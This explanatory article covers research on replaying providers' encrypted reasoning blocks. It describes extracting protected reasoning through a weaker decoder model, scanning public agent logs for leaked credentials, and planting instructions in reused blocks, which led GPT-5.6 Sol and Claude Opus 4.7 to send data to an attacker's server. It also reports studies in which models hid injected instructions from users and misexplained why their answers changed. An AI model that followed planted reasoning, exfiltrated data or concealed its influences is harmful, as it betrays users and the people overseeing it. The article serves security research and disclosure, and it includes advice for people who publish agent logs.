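Green published his finding partly in the hope that someone else would find a way to read the blocks. About ten weeks later, on 10 August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues published a paper describing one. Alexander Panfilov, David Schmotz and Ilia Shumailov contributed equally, and their co-authors were Luca Beurer-Kellner, Joachim Schaeffer, Ameya Prabhu, Jonas Geiping and Maksym Andriushchenko. Five of the eight work in Tübingen, at the ELLIS Institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the Tübingen AI Center or the university. The other affiliations are MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, the security company Snyk and AI Sequrity Company. On 11 August, Green added a note to the top of *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* saying that the team had turned the post into "a real working attack".

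Green had shown that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted genuine blocks outside the session and account they came from. The August team extended that result to Google, mapped which models could use which other models' blocks and, most importantly, found a way to extract the contents as readable text. They ran their tests in early July and spent about $30,000 on API use, a larger effort than Green's weekend of work. Once the method worked, they searched published agent logs for passwords, hid instructions inside blocks and compared the recovered reasoning with that of other companies' models.

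### Three kinds of reuse

Green mostly treated replays as one problem. Panfilov and colleagues divided them into reuse across sessions, across users and across models, because each gives an attacker something different.

Reuse across sessions means sending a block from one conversation in another, or returning blocks out of their original order. Honest developers do this when they shorten a long conversation or edit an earlier message. But it also lets a customer fake a conversation's history. A model treats a returned block as its own earlier thinking, so a customer could take reasoning in which the model agreed to a harmless request and attach it to a harmful one, making it seem that the model had already agreed to the harmful request.

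Reuse across users means sending a block that the provider issued to a different customer. This can be legitimate. For example, an agent may work on a research task for many hours, and a colleague may want to continue from a published copy of the session without paying to repeat the work. The danger is that anyone who finds a saved session can do the same. An attacker can also publish a session containing a doctored history and wait for somebody to continue it.

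Reuse across models lets honest customers switch models in the middle of a task. It also lets an attacker choose which of the provider's models reads the block, and the August method depends on this choice.

A provider could allow or forbid each of the three separately, although the paper presents them as increasingly permissive. The choice matters because different attackers need different ones. A company that wants to train its own model on a rival's reasoning can generate all the blocks it needs in its own account, so checking who owns a block would not stop it. That check would, however, stop a stranger who has someone else's log.

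### Which models could use which blocks

To test whether models could read each other's blocks, the researchers took six models from each provider and tried each model's blocks in the other five from that provider, for a total of 30 combinations per provider. A combination counted as compatible if the receiving model responded to the blocks' contents. All 30 combinations were compatible for Google, 25 for Anthropic and 15 for OpenAI.

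All five of Anthropic's failures involved blocks from Claude Fable 5, which no other Claude model could use. Anyone who wanted Fable 5's reasoning would therefore have had to get it from Fable 5 itself. The researchers later tested how accurately they could recover reasoning for six Claude models, not including Fable 5.

OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, could use blocks from its older models, but the older models could not use blocks from GPT-5.6. A customer would therefore keep the old reasoning when upgrading to GPT-5.6 but lose the new reasoning when going back to GPT-5. An attacker who wanted to read GPT-5.6's reasoning also could not take the block to an old model with weaker protections. In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security company Xint had found another way to move reasoning between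 OpenAI's models, in the process that condenses long conversations.

The researchers mention only one gap for Google, and it is outside the set of six. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did not respond to reasoning from the older Gemini 2.5 series, although a Gemini model designed for robots did.

Nobody has established why the Claude models resisted reuse across models in Green's tests but not in the August ones. The August experiments suggest that the placement of the blocks may also have mattered. Models differed in where in a conversation they would use a replayed block, partly because some of them discard reasoning from earlier turns. If Green put a block where the receiving Claude model ignored old reasoning, the block would have looked incompatible even though the model could have used it elsewhere.

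### The decoder model

Green could get a server to accept a block, and occasionally saw its contents in an answer, but could not make this happen at will. Panfilov and colleagues did it with two requests. In the first, they gave a strong model a problem and kept the encrypted reasoning block returned with the answer. In the second, they opened a new session with a weaker model from the same provider, attached the block unchanged and got the model to repeat the reasoning in its visible answer.

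The weaker model is called the decoder model, but the provider's server does the decrypting, as it would for any customer continuing a task. The server then gives the text to the decoder model as if it were that model's own earlier thinking, and the model only has to copy it out. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 for Anthropic's blocks, GPT-5.6 Luna for OpenAI's and Gemini Robotics 1.6 for Google's.

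On Snyk's website, Panfilov and colleagues illustrate the method with a small arithmetic problem. A customer asks Claude Opus 4.8 for the largest prime factor of 8,139,881. The visible answer is 5,003, because the number is 1,627 × 5,003. The reasoning is in a block of more than 36,000 unreadable characters. When the customer sends this block to Haiku 4.5 in a new session, Haiku writes out how Opus tried dividing by 3, 7, 11, 13 and so on until it reached 1,627.

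This works without anyone learning the provider's key. Cryptographers call a system that decrypts messages for an outsider a decryption oracle, and designers of encrypted protocols work hard to avoid building one by accident. The provider built this one deliberately, because a model needs the decrypted reasoning to continue from it. The mistake was letting the outsider choose the model and the session.

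OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a separate, organised effort to extract protected reasoning from its models. The company first observed this effort in the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models' interactions and didn't break the encryption either.

The method was also cheap. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720, or about seven cents each, assuming 12,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per trace. This excludes the cost of having a strong model do the reasoning, but an attacker who collects blocks from other people's saved sessions avoids that cost because those people have already paid it.

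### Why a weaker model gave up what others withheld

Providers train their best models to refuse requests to reveal their hidden reasoning, and add filters that look for suspicious requests or for answers that copy the hidden text. According to Panfilov and colleagues, models designed mainly for low cost and speed often lack these defences.

Because the cheap model can read the flagship's blocks, an attacker who wants the flagship's reasoning only has to get past the cheap model's weak defences. Those defences would be reasonable if the cheap model could reveal only its own reasoning, which a competitor wouldn't pay much for. The flagship itself receives only an ordinary programming problem, so a provider watching it for extraction attempts would see nothing unusual.

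The researchers' experience with the different decoder models fits this explanation. With Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model available, one approach worked for all the Claude models whose blocks it decoded. OpenAI's blocks were much harder. The older OpenAI models could read only their own blocks, so the researchers had to use a decoder from the newest generation, GPT-5.6 Luna, which was more capable than Haiku and better defended. They had to adapt their approach to different blocks and make many attempts. OpenAI's API also stopped some answers that copied long passages of the original reasoning, though the researchers eventually got around this.

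Safeguards can differ greatly even between two leading models from the same company. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the older model could read the newer one's blocks, an attacker would use the older model, and the improvement would protect very little.

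Still, weak safeguards may be only part of the reason the August team succeeded where Green had failed. Green wrote, "I'm not a jailbreak expert", while Andriushchenko, one of the August paper's senior authors, had published research on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what it was trained to refuse. The team also had far more time and money. They acknowledge that someone could extract reasoning directly from a strong model, but argue that this would be harder because the attacker would have to defeat both the model's training and the filters around it.

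Green had also set the task of getting a model to reveal a secret it had been told not to show, which is harder than copying out a solution to a programming problem. In a closely similar example, Panfilov and colleagues told GPT-5 to pick an obscure topic in chemistry, think it through in private and reply only with the word "Ready", without revealing the topic. GPT-5 replied as instructed, and the researchers then had GPT-5.6 Luna decode the block. The recovered text runs through several named chemical reactions before settling on the Neber rearrangement.

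The text also contains repeated reminders of the order, including "No reveal" and "Visible only Ready". This supports the guess that Green's blocks carried both the secret and the instruction to keep it. With the right prompting, Luna copied out the reminders along with everything else. This is a single example on a chemistry topic, which is less sensitive than the secrets Green had in mind, so it doesn't show how often the method would have worked in Green's tests.

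Recovered reasoning could also contain harmful details that the model had left out of its answer.

### How closely the lengths matched

A decoder model generates text word by word like any other model, so when it copies a reasoning trace it can skip a passage, paraphrase or make something up. The researchers couldn't compare its copies with the original traces, which only the providers had. But they knew how long each original was, because providers report the number of reasoning tokens they bill for.

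For the test, they used problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Each of 17 models worked on 120 problems, which gives about 2,000 traces. The researchers recovered the reasoning from each block and then had to count its tokens. Different models divide text into tokens differently, so they sent the recovered text back to the model that had done the original reasoning, this time as ordinary input, and noted how many tokens the provider counted. They could then calculate

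ratio = tokens in the recovered text ÷ reasoning tokens billed for the original.

A perfect copy would have a ratio of about 1. If the decoder model recovered only half the text, the ratio would be 0.5. Panfilov and colleagues report a median of 1.00 for all three providers, with between 82% and 89% of the recovered traces within 5% of the original length. The test had a limit of 12,000 tokens, so it doesn't cover the very long traces that models produce on the hardest problems.

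These results rule out some kinds of failure. If the decoder models had been summarising, the recovered texts would have been much shorter than the originals. The summaries that providers show to customers are about a fifth as long as the recovered traces. A decoder model that invented its text without reading the block would have had no basis for writing 500 tokens rather than 8,000.

For OpenAI and Google, however, the match is less impressive because the researchers used length to choose which copies to keep. For each OpenAI block, they generated up to 50 copies and kept the one whose length was closest to the original's. If a decoder model simply made up its text, with lengths spread evenly between 0 and 12,000 tokens, one attempt would have about a 3% chance of landing within 5% of a 4,000-token original, but the best of 50 attempts would do so about four times in five. The lengths of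 made-up text would be unlikely to be spread so evenly, and the researchers did not need all 50 attempts every time, but a good match after that much selection is still weak evidence by itself.

For Google, they generated up to 20 copies, picked the three closest in length and had another Gemini model combine them. They found the Gemini copies noisier than Claude's.

The Claude results are the most convincing. The researchers discarded refusals and obvious failures but did not select copies by length, and Haiku's copies still came out at about the right length. Repeated copies of the same block were also consistent with one another, whereas a model making up text would be expected to produce different content each time.

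Another part of the paper suggests that the match may be worse on other kinds of problem. To study how providers summarise reasoning, the researchers decoded traces for problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, and kept only those within 5% of the original length. This left 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, with one per problem. The two AIME exams that year had 30 problems, so if the researchers tried them all, 60% of the Opus traces and half of the Sol traces passed, well below the rates for Codeforces.

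### Evidence about the words themselves

Two texts can have the same length but differ in important details. If Haiku had written that Opus tried 1,637 instead of 1,627, the token count would probably not have changed. A wrong digit in a password would probably not change it either. Panfilov and colleagues concede that they cannot verify every recovered token, and describe their decoder models as "fuzzy".

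The best evidence that the decoded text is accurate is that it contains details the decoder model could not have guessed. The model received the block but not the original problem, so the correct names and numbers in its solution had to come from the block. Green's social security number example was persuasive for the same reason, but here the reasoning applies to whole pages of text.

The providers' own summaries offer a further check on the recovered text, because a separate model writes each one from the real trace, independently of the decoder model. On one AIME problem about the area of a triangle, Opus 4.8's summary and the text recovered by the decoder follow the same steps to the correct area, 507√3. Both also contain the number 225 in an early, wrong value for the area. This shared error is hard to explain unless both texts come from the same source, whereas the correct steps could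 match simply because there is one obvious way to solve the problem.

The researchers also tested the method on material where they knew some of what the reasoning should contain. ClawBench is a set of everyday online tasks, such as booking a flight, that AI agents carry out on behalf of a fictional person whose name, address and other personal details are published. The researchers decoded blocks from 75 published runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and 81 by GPT-5.5 and looked for these details. They found the person's name, street address and email address in the reasoning of both models, and a password or session token only in Opus 4.7's.

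When a detail is missing, the decoder model may have left it out, or the agent may never have mentioned it in its reasoning, so the test can't give an error rate. It does show that the method could recover exact strings, including an apartment number and an email address, from other people's sessions.

The researchers could have run a stricter test by asking a model to repeat a long list of random numbers in its reasoning and then counting how many the decoder model got right. The first model would still have departed from the list in some traces, but a decoder that reproduced hundreds of random numbers in order could hardly have made them up. The providers could go further and compare the recovered texts with the decrypted originals.

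For some blocks, the researchers gave a stronger model several imperfect copies along with the original block and had it produce a single corrected version. This may well have repaired copying errors, but it could also have smoothed out oddities in the original, which makes the wording harder to judge. The step also qualifies the paper's claim that an attacker can recover reasoning without involving a heavily protected model, since the stronger model for Claude was Opus 4.8. However, the step was optional, and Haiku's unedited copies were already close to the right length.

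These uncertainties matter more for some uses of the text than for others. A company that trains a model on thousands of recovered traces can tolerate occasional wrong words. Someone looking for a password needs every character to be right, but can check the result by trying to log in.

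## Passwords, keys and personal data in published agent logs

An agent log, the saved record of an agent's session, often includes the encrypted reasoning blocks along with the messages, commands and results. Researchers publish these logs so others can check benchmark results. Programmers share them as examples or upload them with the rest of a project.

Publishing an encrypted reasoning block did little harm as long as only the provider could open it. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* showed that a block could be replayed from a different account, which removed that protection. Panfilov and colleagues then got a decoder model to copy out the contents, so anyone with an API account could read all of the model's reasoning in a published log.

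The log's owner could do little about this. Suppose a developer's agent has used a database password, and the developer searches the log and deletes every copy found before publishing it. The search misses any copy inside an encrypted reasoning block, because the ciphertext looks like random characters. A developer who suspected that a block contained the password would have to delete the whole block, and few people would think of deleting what looks like meaningless data.

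### The scan of 6,708 sessions

To find out how much had leaked this way, Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public agent sessions from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Hugging Face, where people share AI models and datasets. They decoded 315,320 blocks, 237,209 from GPT models and 78,111 from Claude. They also collected Gemini sessions, but these apparently contributed nothing to the results, since the GPT and Claude figures add up to the total.

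Language models then labelled the decoded blocks in two rounds. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 read every block and listed anything that might be sensitive. The researchers wanted this round to flag too much rather than too little, and it flagged 27,165 blocks (8.6%). Many of the listed items were harmless, such as dummy keys made of x's or setting names with no value attached. In the second round, a model judged whether each item had the form of a genuine secret or personal detail. This left 1,028 blocks (0.3% of the total) with at least one such item, from 328 sessions (4.9%).

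The rate for sessions is about 15 times the rate for blocks because a session had 47 blocks on average, and a single leaking block is enough to count the session. If the leaks had fallen on blocks at random, and every session had 47 blocks, the share of affected sessions would have been

1 − (1 − 0.00326)⁴⁷ ≈ 14%.

The real figure is much lower, mainly because leaks cluster in the same sessions. An agent that needs a password to repair a database connection is likely to mention it several times, and the affected sessions had about three leaking blocks each. Variation in session length would also lower the figure.

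The session rate, about one in twenty, is the more relevant figure for someone deciding whether to publish a log. However, both rates include benchmark runs, in which much of the personal data is invented.

### How the totals fit together

The paper gives several totals for the items it found: 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, 912 items in all, and 704 items from genuine user sessions. They are all counts of distinct values, so a password that appears in ten blocks counts once. They differ in which sessions and which kinds of item they cover. Adding up the paper's detailed categories gives this breakdown:

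| Kind of item | All sessions | Genuine user sessions | Genuine sessions, found only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The 912 is the sum of the first three rows for all sessions and leaves out the 29 "other" items. The 704 includes "other" items but leaves out benchmarks, so the comparable total is 941.

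The 126 credentials from genuine sessions were 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. An API key or access token lets a program use a service in its owner's name. A private key can let someone log in to a server or pose as the key's owner. The personal information consisted of 130 names, 36 postal addresses, 30 email addresses, 4 phone numbers, 3 dates of birth and 1 government ID number.

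Half of the 704 items are technical identifiers, and 279 of those are file or repository paths. A path can reveal a username or the name of an unannounced project but rarely lets anyone break into a system, so the 330 credentials and personal details are a better measure of serious leaks.

### Real people and invented ones

The headline figures of 367 and 182 include data about fictional people. In one published ClawBench run, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went over the private data of the benchmark's fictional customer, Alex Green, while booking a flight. All nine payment cards in the scan came from benchmark sessions, as did six of the seven government ID numbers and 39 of the 72 passwords, but 62 of the 69 API keys came from genuine sessions.

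An illustration on Snyk's website shows access keys, a passport number and a payment card in a decoded block from what the caption calls a published agent session. Readers could easily take the card for a real person's. The scan found no payment cards in genuine sessions, so the card presumably belonged to an invented person or was made up for the picture.

The researchers could not separate the two groups perfectly. A benchmark session may contain a real key, and a programmer's ordinary session may contain many made-up customers used to test software. But some of the people were very probably real. In one genuine session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through what appear to be a hair salon's accounts, with names next to treatments, prices and commissions. Those people had little way of knowing that their details were in an encrypted block on a public website.

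### The 64 items missing from the visible log

Most of the secrets also appeared in plain text elsewhere in the log, where anyone could have copied them without decoding anything. These included 51 of the 62 API keys and 31 of the 33 passwords.

The scan found the remaining 64 of the 704 items, or 9%, only in the reasoning. They include 11 API keys, 3 access tokens, 2 passwords and 13 personal details. For these logs, at least, reading the blocks added only 16 credentials to what was already public.

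Panfilov and colleagues argue that the 9% is not the main concern, because all 62 API keys would still have been in the reasoning blocks even if every owner had carefully cleaned the visible text. This is a fair point about cleaning, since the number of secrets found only in the reasoning was small partly because so many owners had left the same secrets in the visible text.

The researchers suggest that the owner may have removed the missing items from the visible text before publishing, or that the model may have drawn them from its memory. A copying error by the decoder model could also produce such an item. If the decoder got one character of a key wrong, the resulting string would appear nowhere else in the log, so it would look like a secret found only in the reasoning and count as an extra distinct key. A few of the 64 may therefore be miscopied versions of visible items.

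### Asking an agent to remove a secret

Panfilov and colleagues found that leaks often followed a request to anonymise or clean up a session, which an owner might expect to make the log safer. To carry out the request, the model went back through the history and listed in its reasoning the values it had to remove, which could put those secrets into a reasoning block.

An agent asked to remove the keys from a project before it goes on GitHub may list every key next to its replacement in its reasoning. Even after the agent removes the keys from the files and the developer removes them from the visible log, the encrypted reasoning block still contains the full list. In one published session, GPT-5.2 Codex wrote out API keys this way while preparing a repository for release.

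A model can do the same without being asked to clean anything. In another session, a user pasted an API key into the chat. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised this as a security problem, but it copied the key into its reasoning and then reminded itself not to repeat it in the answer the user would see.

The paper describes cleanup as a recurring trigger but does not count how many leaks came from it.

### Why models write secrets down

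*Leaky Thoughts*, the 2025 study in which models ignored instructions to use placeholders, helps explain this behaviour. Its first author is Tommaso Green, not Matthew Green. The study used open models whose reasoning anyone can read, so it didn't need a decoder. The researchers invented 20 people with 26 personal details each and asked models whether to share a particular detail in situations such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment.

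Most of the reasoning models wrote a placeholder in no more than about 1% of their traces. The researchers labelled a sample of leaks by hand and found that about three quarters were simple recollection, such as a model writing down someone's age when asked about it. They compared this to being told not to think of a pink elephant. An agent told to delete a key has a similar problem, because it has to identify the key first.

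The researchers also tried replacing the personal details in a finished reasoning trace with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. The models then leaked slightly less in their answers, but their usefulness fell by about 8 percentage points on average. A provider that automatically removed personal details from its models' reasoning might therefore make the models less useful.

Leaks were far more common in the 2025 study *Leaky Thoughts* than in the August scan, but the two results are compatible. Every prompt in the study contained a personal profile and a question about it, while most steps in a programming session involve nothing private.

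Private data left in old reasoning can also leak without a decoder. In one test in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, the researcher removed a person's record from a conversation but left the model's earlier reasoning about it. When the user then asked what the model had found, the open model Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations. Someone who resumes a partly cleaned log could see private data reappear in the same way.

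### Distinct keys, not necessarily live ones

The paper calls the 62 API keys "distinct", meaning that they were all different. It does not report that anyone tested whether they still worked, though some press reports called all of them "live". Testing the keys without their owners' permission would have raised legal and ethical problems.

Some of the keys had probably also stopped working. The researchers told the second model to judge only the form of each value and to ignore any statement that a key had expired, had been revoked or was only for testing, so keys that no longer worked would still be counted.

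The confusion may come from the researchers' wording. The paper refers to "live credentials" in the session where GPT-5.2 Codex was preparing a repository, and Snyk's website describes one find as a live database URL. Each phrase describes a single example, and a "live" database can mean the one a business uses every day rather than a test copy.

For comparison, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the security company Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of them. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, covering an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. Secrets left in readable text have clearly been a much bigger problem so far than encrypted reasoning blocks. But a scanner that looks for keys in readable text would miss a key inside an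 encrypted block, so owners who rely on such scanners could wrongly conclude that a log contains no secrets.

### How far to trust the counts

The labelling may have overcounted or undercounted leaks. The second model judged only 6,950 of the 27,165 blocks that Haiku had flagged, and it isn't clear how the researchers chose them. If the rest contained genuine items at the same rate, about 4,000 blocks would have leaked something instead of 1,028. The true number is probably lower than 4,000, because the researchers may have skipped blocks that contained only routine technical details. File paths, web addresses and internal identifiers made up 78% of everything Haiku flagged.

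Other rules pushed the count up. The second model had to accept any item it was unsure about. It sometimes judged several values together and accepted the whole group if at least one was genuine. This may explain why file paths are the largest category in the final count, even though they did not count as sensitive under the instructions. The figures for keys and passwords are probably more reliable, because these have a more recognisable form, but the paper gives no error rate for either model.

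The 4.9% figure is not an estimate for agent users in general, because the researchers used sessions they could find that still contained blocks, and three quarters of the blocks came from GPT models. They expect private logs to contain more secrets, since people are more careful with what they publish and companies' agents handle more sensitive material. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. An attacker would also have to obtain a private log first.

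### What happened to the recovered secrets

Panfilov and colleagues had to expose strangers' secrets to count them. They write that they worked in an isolated environment and deleted the secrets as soon as the automatic labelling and counting were done. Before publishing, they gave their preliminary findings to Hugging Face, Microsoft (which owns GitHub) and the model providers so that these companies could protect the people affected.

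The deletion cannot have been complete, since the paper prints decoded excerpts with parts of the secrets masked. The isolation was also limited, because using Haiku 4.5 as a labeller meant sending decoded text, including text from OpenAI's models, to the servers of Anthropic or its cloud partners.

Deleting the secrets was still the responsible choice, but it prevents anyone from rechecking the labels against the full set or looking for misspelt keys among the 64.

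### Advice for people who publish logs

If an agent had access to anything private, the log's owner should remove all reasoning blocks before sharing the log. Panfilov and colleagues say this is the only effective way to clean it, because the owner cannot edit a block's contents. The owner should also check any readable summary of the reasoning, which may contain the same secret. If Google has attached the encrypted text to a tool call, the owner has to delete that field and keep the call.

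A log without its encrypted reasoning blocks is still useful for checking what the agent did. The main loss is that nobody can resume the session with the model's earlier reasoning intact.

The researchers advise owners of logs that are already public to treat everything the model reasoned about as disclosed, and any secrets in it as stolen. The August method no longer works, but someone may have decoded the blocks while it did. Deleting the log now would not remove copies that other people have downloaded. If the provider later retires the encryption keys for old blocks, that would not protect a password someone has already read.

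Owners should therefore quickly replace every password, API key and token that the agent could have seen. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes an experiment that sent nearly 2 million bait prompts to AI providers to see whether anyone would steal from them. Thieves tried stolen keys for Amazon's cloud service within hours. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. The keys came from breaches at providers rather than published logs, but thieves have the same reason to act quickly in either case.

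## Instructions hidden inside a reused block

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green warned developers of chat applications in May that replaying a block might add something to a conversation, as well as reveal information from the block. When someone types a message to a company's chatbot, the company's program combines it with the earlier conversation and sends everything to the model's provider as structured data, with a label on each part. If the program doesn't check its input carefully, a user can insert labelled parts of their own, including an encrypted reasoning block. Green thought this could make the model "behave in unpredictable ways" and told developers to sanitize their inputs, which in practice means making sure that anything a user sends is treated only as the user's words.

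The user could not write a fake block, but while blocks worked in other accounts, the user could insert a genuine one from elsewhere. A shop's chatbot might then carry on as if it had already decided to approve a refund. Green did not report trying this. In the replay tests, a number had carried over from a block into an answer, but that does not show that a block can change what a model does. The August team went further in two demonstrations with a different kind of victim, someone who resumes a saved session without knowing that an attacker has tampered with it.

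### Prompt injection and the model's own reasoning

Prompt injection means putting instructions into material that a model will read, so that it follows them as if they came from someone entitled to give it instructions. In a typical case, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains a hidden command to send the user's files to a stranger. The model receives everything as one stream of text, with markers showing which parts come from the user, a tool or another source. The model is supposed to use these markers to decide which instructions to follow.

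Providers have rules for how models should treat instructions they encounter. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a statement of how the company wants its models to behave, tells Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information rather than commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but not simply follow them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that assigns a level of authority to each instruction, whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer or a user.

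A model's own reasoning fits awkwardly into such schemes. It isn't an order from a person, but the model is meant to rely on it, because an agent that distrusted its earlier conclusions would have to start again after every tool call. Anthropic also asks Claude not to act in ways that contradict a completed reasoning process, so that the reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour. Acting on completed reasoning is sensible if Claude produced it, but helps an attacker who planted it. Strictly, a planted block probably counts as content that a user has supplied, so Claude should not obey instructions in it, but Claude has no obvious way to tell that the block isn't its own.

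Models are poor at this even when the markers are correct. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, put fake reasoning into web pages that agents had to summarise. Ordinary hidden commands rarely got the agents to upload a secret file, but commands with fake reasoning worked more than half the time on every model tested. In related tests, absurd justifications worked about as well as sensible ones, which suggests the models did not examine the argument. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers kept the argument but rewrote it in a different style.

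They also trained a classifier to estimate, from a model's internal activity, whether it was treating a passage as its own reasoning. They tested it on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, using a conversation about gardening. The reasoning in the conversation scored 85% on average, both with the correct markers and when the researchers marked it as the user's words, so the model apparently relied on how the text sounded.

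One of the provider's own models wrote the text in a reused block, and the provider's server presents it as reasoning, so the style and the markers match without any imitation. It would be surprising if such a block influenced a model less than a forgery on a web page does, though Ye and colleagues did not test encrypted blocks.

### What the two models did

Panfilov and colleagues began with OpenAI's models. They took a block from o4-mini, an older and smaller model, that contained an instruction to copy presentation files to an outside server. They attached this block when they asked GPT-5.6 Sol, which could read o4-mini's blocks, to write a script that would add a closing slide to a presentation. Sol wrote a script that added the slide and also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server, although the user had not mentioned uploading.

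The paper calls this request unrelated to the planted instruction, which is only partly true. The user had not asked for an upload, but both concerned presentation files, so the instruction applied directly to the task. The example doesn't show what Sol would have done with the same block if the user had asked about something else.

The second demonstration, with Anthropic's models, was closer to a real attack. It used PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents try to improve a language model by training it further. The runs are long and expensive to repeat, so someone might well want to continue a published one. The researchers took the log of such a run and inserted a block from Claude Haiku 4.5 with a hidden instruction to keep notes on the research methods in a file and upload it to an outside server after each update. Claude Opus 4.7, working in Claude Code, then continued the run and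 followed the instruction, uploading the file after every change. Opus sent the data itself, whereas Sol had only written a script that would do harm when the user ran it.

Sol and Opus 4.7 both come from generations that read reasoning from earlier in a conversation by default. A model that discards old reasoning would also discard an old planted block. Retaining that reasoning helps newer agents keep track of their work, but it also gives attackers more places to hide an instruction.

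### How much the demonstrations prove

A model would not pick the attacker's server by chance, so coincidence can't explain either result. A planted block can therefore change what a strong model does. The paper gives no success rates or number of attempts, so Opus may have followed the instructions every time or once in twenty tries. Both instructions could also pass for ordinary office routine, and a model might refuse something more blatant.

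The paper also doesn't compare the attack with ordinary prompt injection, although the researchers had the material to do so. They adapted the first instruction from *Skill-Inject*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers about attacks through skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. They could have put the instruction in a readable file, run both versions many times and measured whether the model followed it more often when it was hidden in a block.

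Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in November with two open models, in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*. An agent had to summarise a business document that contained a malicious request. The request failed in all 400 runs when it was written as ordinary instructions. When presented as the model's own reasoning, it succeeded in up to 50% of runs with MiniMax-M2.5 and up to 16% with GLM-5.2. Trust may not explain the whole difference between the two formats, since the reasoning versions also contained a ready-made plan for the task.

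Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing what a planted block does by inserting text directly into models' reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, they asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 questions had one obvious answer (Einstein, in this example) that normally appeared in more than 99% of the lists. After the researchers inserted a thought about leaving that answer out, it appeared in only 7% to 44% of the lists, depending on the model and the reason given. Even reasons that made little sense worked, and DeepSeek-R1 left the answer out more often when the inserted thought expressed hatred of humans than when it raised a plausible objection.

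Hao and colleagues also looked at a few cases in which the same thought appeared elsewhere. The model attributed the omission to the user's request when the thought was in the user's message, but treated it as its own decision when the thought was in the reasoning. This is a small case study, but it shows why a planted block is hard to defend against, because a model can't weigh the authority of an instruction if it has lost track of its source.

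There is also evidence that models don't accept everything that appears in their reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine open models partway through maths, science and logic problems and inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and the beginnings of unrelated trains of thought. The models usually still reached the right answer, and the larger ones did so more reliably. Short expressions of doubt, such as "wait", were important to the recovery.

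The two sets of results can be reconciled. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had already solved, and a wrong step in such a problem conflicts with the rest of the work. A plan to back up a file creates no such conflict, and a question about the greatest scientists has no right answer. Models seem to be fairly good at noticing errors in their reasoning but much worse at noticing that the reasoning isn't theirs. Their recovery from unrelated thoughts also suggests that a planted instruction may have little effect if it is unrelated to the task, which makes the overlap in the presentation example more important.

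These experiments make it plausible that a planted block is more persuasive than the same words on a web page. But none of them used encrypted blocks or the models in the August demonstrations, and nobody has measured the difference for Claude or GPT-5.6.

### Who was exposed

The researchers could not repeat their attacks after reporting them to the providers. Until then, people were most at risk when they continued a session that someone else had created or could have changed. On Snyk's website, Panfilov and colleagues mention shared, cached and third-party sessions. A company might keep its agents' sessions in storage that many employees and contractors can write to. Someone who started a new session and sent back only the blocks that arrived in it was at much less risk.

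A planted instruction might also tell the agent to pass the block on to other sessions, so one tampered log could affect people who had never seen it. The August paper raises this possibility but does not demonstrate it.

Companies that ran chat applications faced the problem Green had described. They could stop inserted blocks by refusing structured data from users, but users could still type text that imitates reasoning. Illendula and colleagues tried this on three other open models that were guarding fictional customer records. The models refused plain requests for the records, but when imitation reasoning was added, 629 of 6,000 attempts (about 10%) made a model write out protected data. In a fifth of those, the data appeared only in the reasoning, which a chatbot's users would not normally see.

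### Why reading the conversation does not help

Reading through a stranger's session before resuming it would not reveal an instruction planted in an encrypted reasoning block, because the instruction is unreadable and the block looks like every other block in the log. In ordinary prompt injection, the malicious text is somewhere in the material in readable form, so a careful reader or a filter may find it. A readable summary beside the block is little reassurance, because Anthropic's server, for one, ignores text that a customer has added there.

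The model may not tell the user about the hidden instructions either. In the document experiment, the agents reported the ordinary instructions in at least 82% of runs in every condition. When the request was written in the style of a model's reasoning and carried its markers, they left it out of their final answers in 68% to 100% of runs. Asking the model afterwards is also unreliable. When Hao and colleagues asked why the obvious answer was missing from a list, the models mostly gave an unrelated explanation. They admitted to the hateful thoughts only 1% to 18% of the time, though one model, Qwen3-235B, admitted to the plausible ones in 71% of cases.

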